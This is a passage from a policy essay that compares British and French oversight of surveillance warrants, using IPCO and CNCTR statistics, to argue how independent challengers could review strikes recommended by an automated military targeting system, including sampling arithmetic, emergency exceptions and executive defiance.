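IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributed the previous year's similarly low refusal figures to careful preparation by the agencies and rigorous review. Some evidence supports this. In 2024 commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases, and they approved most of these after the applicant supplied it or revised the request. IPCO's report for 2019, collected by the research project GUARDINT, adds that commissioners encouraged agencies to brief them well in advance of a novel or contentious application. An agency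 that hears a commissioner's doubts at that stage may change its plans, in which case the statistics won't show a refusal. But the figures would also be low if the judges reviewing applications were reluctant to refuse them.

IPCO staff decide most requests for communications data, which shows who contacted whom and when. In 2024 they sent back 29,129 applications for more work and rejected only 65. A challenger might likewise do more good by sending back weak files for more work than by blocking strikes.

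### The French version

France's system is much closer to the objection that suspends action. The Prime Minister authorises surveillance after receiving a non-binding opinion from an independent commission, the CNCTR. If the Prime Minister overrides an unfavourable opinion, the commission must immediately take the case to the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which has 24 hours to rule. The surveillance cannot begin until the court rules, unless the Prime Minister orders it to start because of a justified emergency.

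Vincent Mazauric, the commission's president, told members of parliament in September 2025 that this threat was a strong enough deterrent that nobody had ever needed to use it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 94*, 2025).

The CNCTR issued 7,375 unfavourable opinions on 835,744 requests over ten years, or just under 1 per cent (CNCTR, 2025). The yearly rate fell from 2 per cent in 2016 to 0.4 per cent in 2025. The services may have learned which requests would fail, or the commission may have become more accommodating.

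The French commission objects to surveillance more often than the British commissioners do, although they can block it by themselves and the French commission cannot. The comparison is rough because British ministers have already approved the warrants that the commissioners see, and the two systems cover different kinds of surveillance. Still, reviewers may object more freely when someone else makes the final decision, which would be a reason to prefer suspension to a full veto.

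### How much time is there?

Even the French court may need a day, so an objection can only stop some kinds of decision.

| Decision | Time available | What an objection could do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a targeting system before anyone uses it | Months | Keep the system out of use until its developer fixes a fault |
| Planned strike | Days to months | Suspend the strike until someone rules |
| Fleeting target | Minutes | Very little, unless the challenger raised it earlier |
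| Self-defence under fire | Seconds | Nothing until afterwards |

France already reviews some automated systems before their use. Intelligence services may run algorithms that look for suspicious patterns in communications, but they must first explain each algorithm's purpose and design to the commission. Mazauric said the commission would not accept an algorithm that was too broad, or one so narrow that it was barely useful. By September 2025 the government had authorised six algorithms, five of which were running. An algorithm produces only an anonymous alert. To find out who triggered it, the service must make a new request, on which the commission gives another opinion.

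A military could use the same two stages, first approving the system and then each named target. A full veto is easiest to justify at the first stage, because soldiers can keep using their older methods while the developer fixes the software.

For a planned strike, the challenger has time to read the file and a second official has time to rule. The law would need a rule for when the challenger misses her deadline. A French amendment proposed in 2026 and published by the Assemblée nationale includes such a rule for automated systems. If the commission failed to give its opinion in time, the Prime Minister could authorise the system but not run it until the Conseil d'État had ruled. A similar rule for strikes would prevent a missed deadline from either letting a strike through or blocking it indefinitely.

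The chance to attack a target can be brief even when the evidence against him is old. If officials put a man on a list a month ago, the challenger could have examined the evidence then. On the night of the attack, the approver would only have to check that this was the same man and who was near him. The earlier review could not cover people whom nobody had identified, such as the farm labourers driving past the raid in Barisha. For them, a challenger could only have helped to set limits in advance, perhaps by insisting that driving near a raid after dark is not enough evidence to justify an attack.

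Soldiers defending themselves under fire cannot wait for a challenger's opinion. The British government also described the strike on Reyaad Khan as self-defence, but MI5 had time to write two assessments of him first. The right to object should therefore depend on how much time officials had, whatever legal label they give the strike.

### Twelve reviewers and 200 recommendations

Twelve reviewers who work eight hours a day and spend four hours on each file can examine 24 files a day. If the system makes 200 recommendations a day, they will read 12 per cent of them.

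Suppose five of the 200 files are bad and the reviewers choose at random. Each bad file has an 88 per cent chance of not being picked, so the reviewers miss all five on about 53 per cent of days (0.88 to the power of five) and pick at least one on about 47 per cent. The exact value of the second figure is slightly higher because they never draw the same file twice.

This overstates the protection. On an average day, the reviewers would read 0.6 of the five bad files, and the other 4.4 would go through unread. The reviewers might also miss the problem in a bad file they did read.

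Random checks are better for detecting faults in the system as a whole. Over a week, the reviewers would have about a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one bad file. If they found the same fault in several, they could ask for the whole system to be suspended, though most of the people in the bad files might be dead by then.

The reviewers would do better to concentrate on the riskiest cases. Suppose 40 of the 200 files have warning signs, such as reliance on a single source or a school nearby, and those 40 include four of the five bad files. If the reviewers read 20 of the 40 and four of the other files, they would read about two bad files a day instead of 0.6. They should choose those four at random, so that they have some chance of finding bad files that have no warning signs and learning from them.

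Reading every file would take 100 reviewers. The military could instead allow the system only 24 recommendations a day, so it would have to choose the strongest cases. France has long capped the number of phone taps its services may run at once. A report covering 2005, also in the GUARDINT collection, suggests that when the cap rose only slightly in a year with many threats, the services favoured new targets over renewing old taps. A limit on strikes could have a similar effect, though commanders might come to treat 24 as a number to reach.

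If the number of files grows and the staff does not, reviewers have less time for each file. The French commission has 14 case officers for about 400 requests a day. That would leave roughly 17 minutes per request if they did nothing else, but the commission also carries out 120 to 130 inspections a year. Many requests are probably routine, but Mazauric warned that the commission would soon exceed its capacity if nothing changed.

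### Delay, leaks and emergencies

If the man in the example is on his way to plant a bomb, people may die because a lawyer's doubts about a report led to the strike being suspended. But a mistaken strike also kills people, and if the chance that he is a combatant is 33 per cent, he is twice as likely to be a civilian. This argument for suspension is much weaker if the reports turn out to be independent and the true figure is 83 per cent. A short deadline would reduce the danger of suspending a strike, as would letting the second official lift the suspension immediately if new intelligence showed that an attack was starting. A full veto has neither safeguard, which is a strong reason not to use one for planned strikes.

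Each new person with clearance might leak secrets or be recruited by a foreign spy. Challengers would be few compared with Maven's users, but they would be unusually attractive to spies because they would read files from several agencies. The agencies could replace informants' names with code numbers and make challengers work in secure offices. A government can also keep the group small, as France does by letting a commission with 22 staff read requests from across its intelligence services.

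Some evidence supports the fear that emergency exceptions will become the rule. In 2024, 9 per cent of Britain's interception warrants and 19 per cent of its hacking warrants were urgent. In France, the share of phone-tap requests that the services called absolutely urgent passed 20 per cent in 2005, after falling the year before. In Britain, IPCO also had to deal with a growing number of communications data requests marked with a priority grade reserved for urgent operational needs. Safeguards can weaken too. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, new regulations temporarily gave British commissioners nine working days instead of three to review an urgent warrant.

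Exceptions have remained a minority in both countries, but one case in five would be a lot if each case were a strike. A commissioner who rejects an urgent warrant can order the recordings destroyed, but nobody can reverse a killing. Later review could still restrain officials if misuse had consequences, such as losing the power to declare an emergency. Publishing how often emergency procedures are used would also help, and French law requires the commission's annual report to count those uses, according to the text on vLex.

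### Can a weak challenger make things worse?

A challenger who is present but rarely succeeds may make an unjust decision look fair. Special advocates have made this criticism of their own work. In December 2004 the House of Lords ruled that Britain's indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects breached their human rights. Three days later, Ian Macdonald QC announced his resignation as a special advocate (JURIST, *Senior lawyer resigns from UK terror tribunal after House of Lords ruling*, 2004). He complained about lending detention "a false legitimacy" in his letter, which appears in Garden Court Chambers' *Ian Macdonald QC resigns from SIAC*.

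Rick Scannell also resigned, explaining in his letter (Garden Court Chambers, *Rick Scannell resigns from SIAC*) that he could not in good conscience take part in proceedings that "would purport to test" whether continued detention was lawful when the Lords had already condemned the law behind it.

Macdonald's view had changed. In evidence reproduced by Statewatch, he told a parliamentary committee that SIAC was at first a very big improvement on what came before. In later testimony to Canadian MPs, published on openparliament.ca, he described his decision as a balancing exercise. He had stayed after 2001 because he thought he might make a difference, but came to believe that this mattered less than the legitimacy he was lending to detention.

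The Independent's *More lawyers threaten to quit over Belmarsh* reported that five other members of the 19-strong panel were considering resigning. By Macdonald's account, only one left when he did. He never publicly criticised those who stayed, and they could reasonably have thought the detainees would be worse off without them.

Some judges have been just as critical. Lord Steyn, dissenting in *Roberts v Parole Board* (2005), wrote that deciding a prisoner's parole on secret evidence, with a special advocate representing his interests, involved "a phantom hearing only". In *Al Rawi*, Lord Kerr warned that evidence protected from challenge "may positively mislead" the judge who relies on it. In the Agent X case, MI5 reassured its inspectors by citing the answers it had given to the special advocates, so the advocates' questions made a false account more believable.

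A minister could mislead the public about strikes by announcing, truthfully, that independent challengers review the system's recommendations, even if they read only 12 per cent of them and lost most of their objections. A veto could make the problem worse, because people might assume that a challenger had approved every strike she did not block. The government should therefore have to publish how many files the challengers read, how often they objected, how often they were overruled, and how often an agency refused to show them evidence. Publishing these figures would make it harder to present a bad system as a good one, though it would not make the system fair.

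### If the executive ignores the objection

Most of the detainees stayed locked up after the ruling of December 2004, because the Lords had made a declaration of incompatibility, which states that a law breaches human rights but leaves it in force. Scannell complained in his letter about how little effect the declaration had. The detention powers did not lapse until March 2005.

A government can also weaken a challenger before she objects. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority, and the Commissioner did not get them until September 2024. French services can keep the commission from reading a file by labelling it a matter of sovereignty. A government could withdraw a challenger's clearance, or send people to take her notes, as Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office* describes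 in the case of Rachel Toney.

In France, a separate office called the GIC makes the rules harder to bypass by standing between the phone companies and the intelligence services. Its director, Pascal Chauve, explains in the CNCTR volume that it gives the services only the data they are entitled to and cuts off surveillance that exceeds its authorisation. A military could build a similar check into its targeting software, so that no order reached a weapon while an objection was pending. But the GIC works for the Prime Minister, and such a check would stop an impatient officer more reliably than it would stop a head of government who controlled the people running it.

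The crew could also refuse to fire. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, but a drone crew usually cannot see enough of the intelligence to judge whether a strike is lawful. The law could make it unlawful to order a strike while an objection is pending, and the software could show the crew that one exists. The crew would then need to know only whether the procedure had been followed, not whether the informant was lying. Refusing would still take courage. Only two of the 19 special advocates resigned in 2004, even though they did not risk a court martial by resigning.

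The legislature could act more slowly but with less personal risk. The law could require the government to notify the legislature's intelligence committee within a day of overriding an objection, and let the challenger send the notice if the government did not. Members of parliament already hold four of the nine seats on the French commission, so some of them could learn of a dispute without relying on ministers. Notice would come too late to stop the first strike, but members could question ministers and refuse to fund further strikes. They might do neither if the government had a loyal majority.

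The French procedure works as a deterrent because prime ministers expect to obey the court. If a government were willing to defy its own judges, the challenger's written objection might mainly help a later prosecutor or inquiry. Someone allegedly erased a special forces server before the Afghanistan inquiry began, which is a reason to make the challenger store a copy of every objection where the agency cannot reach it.
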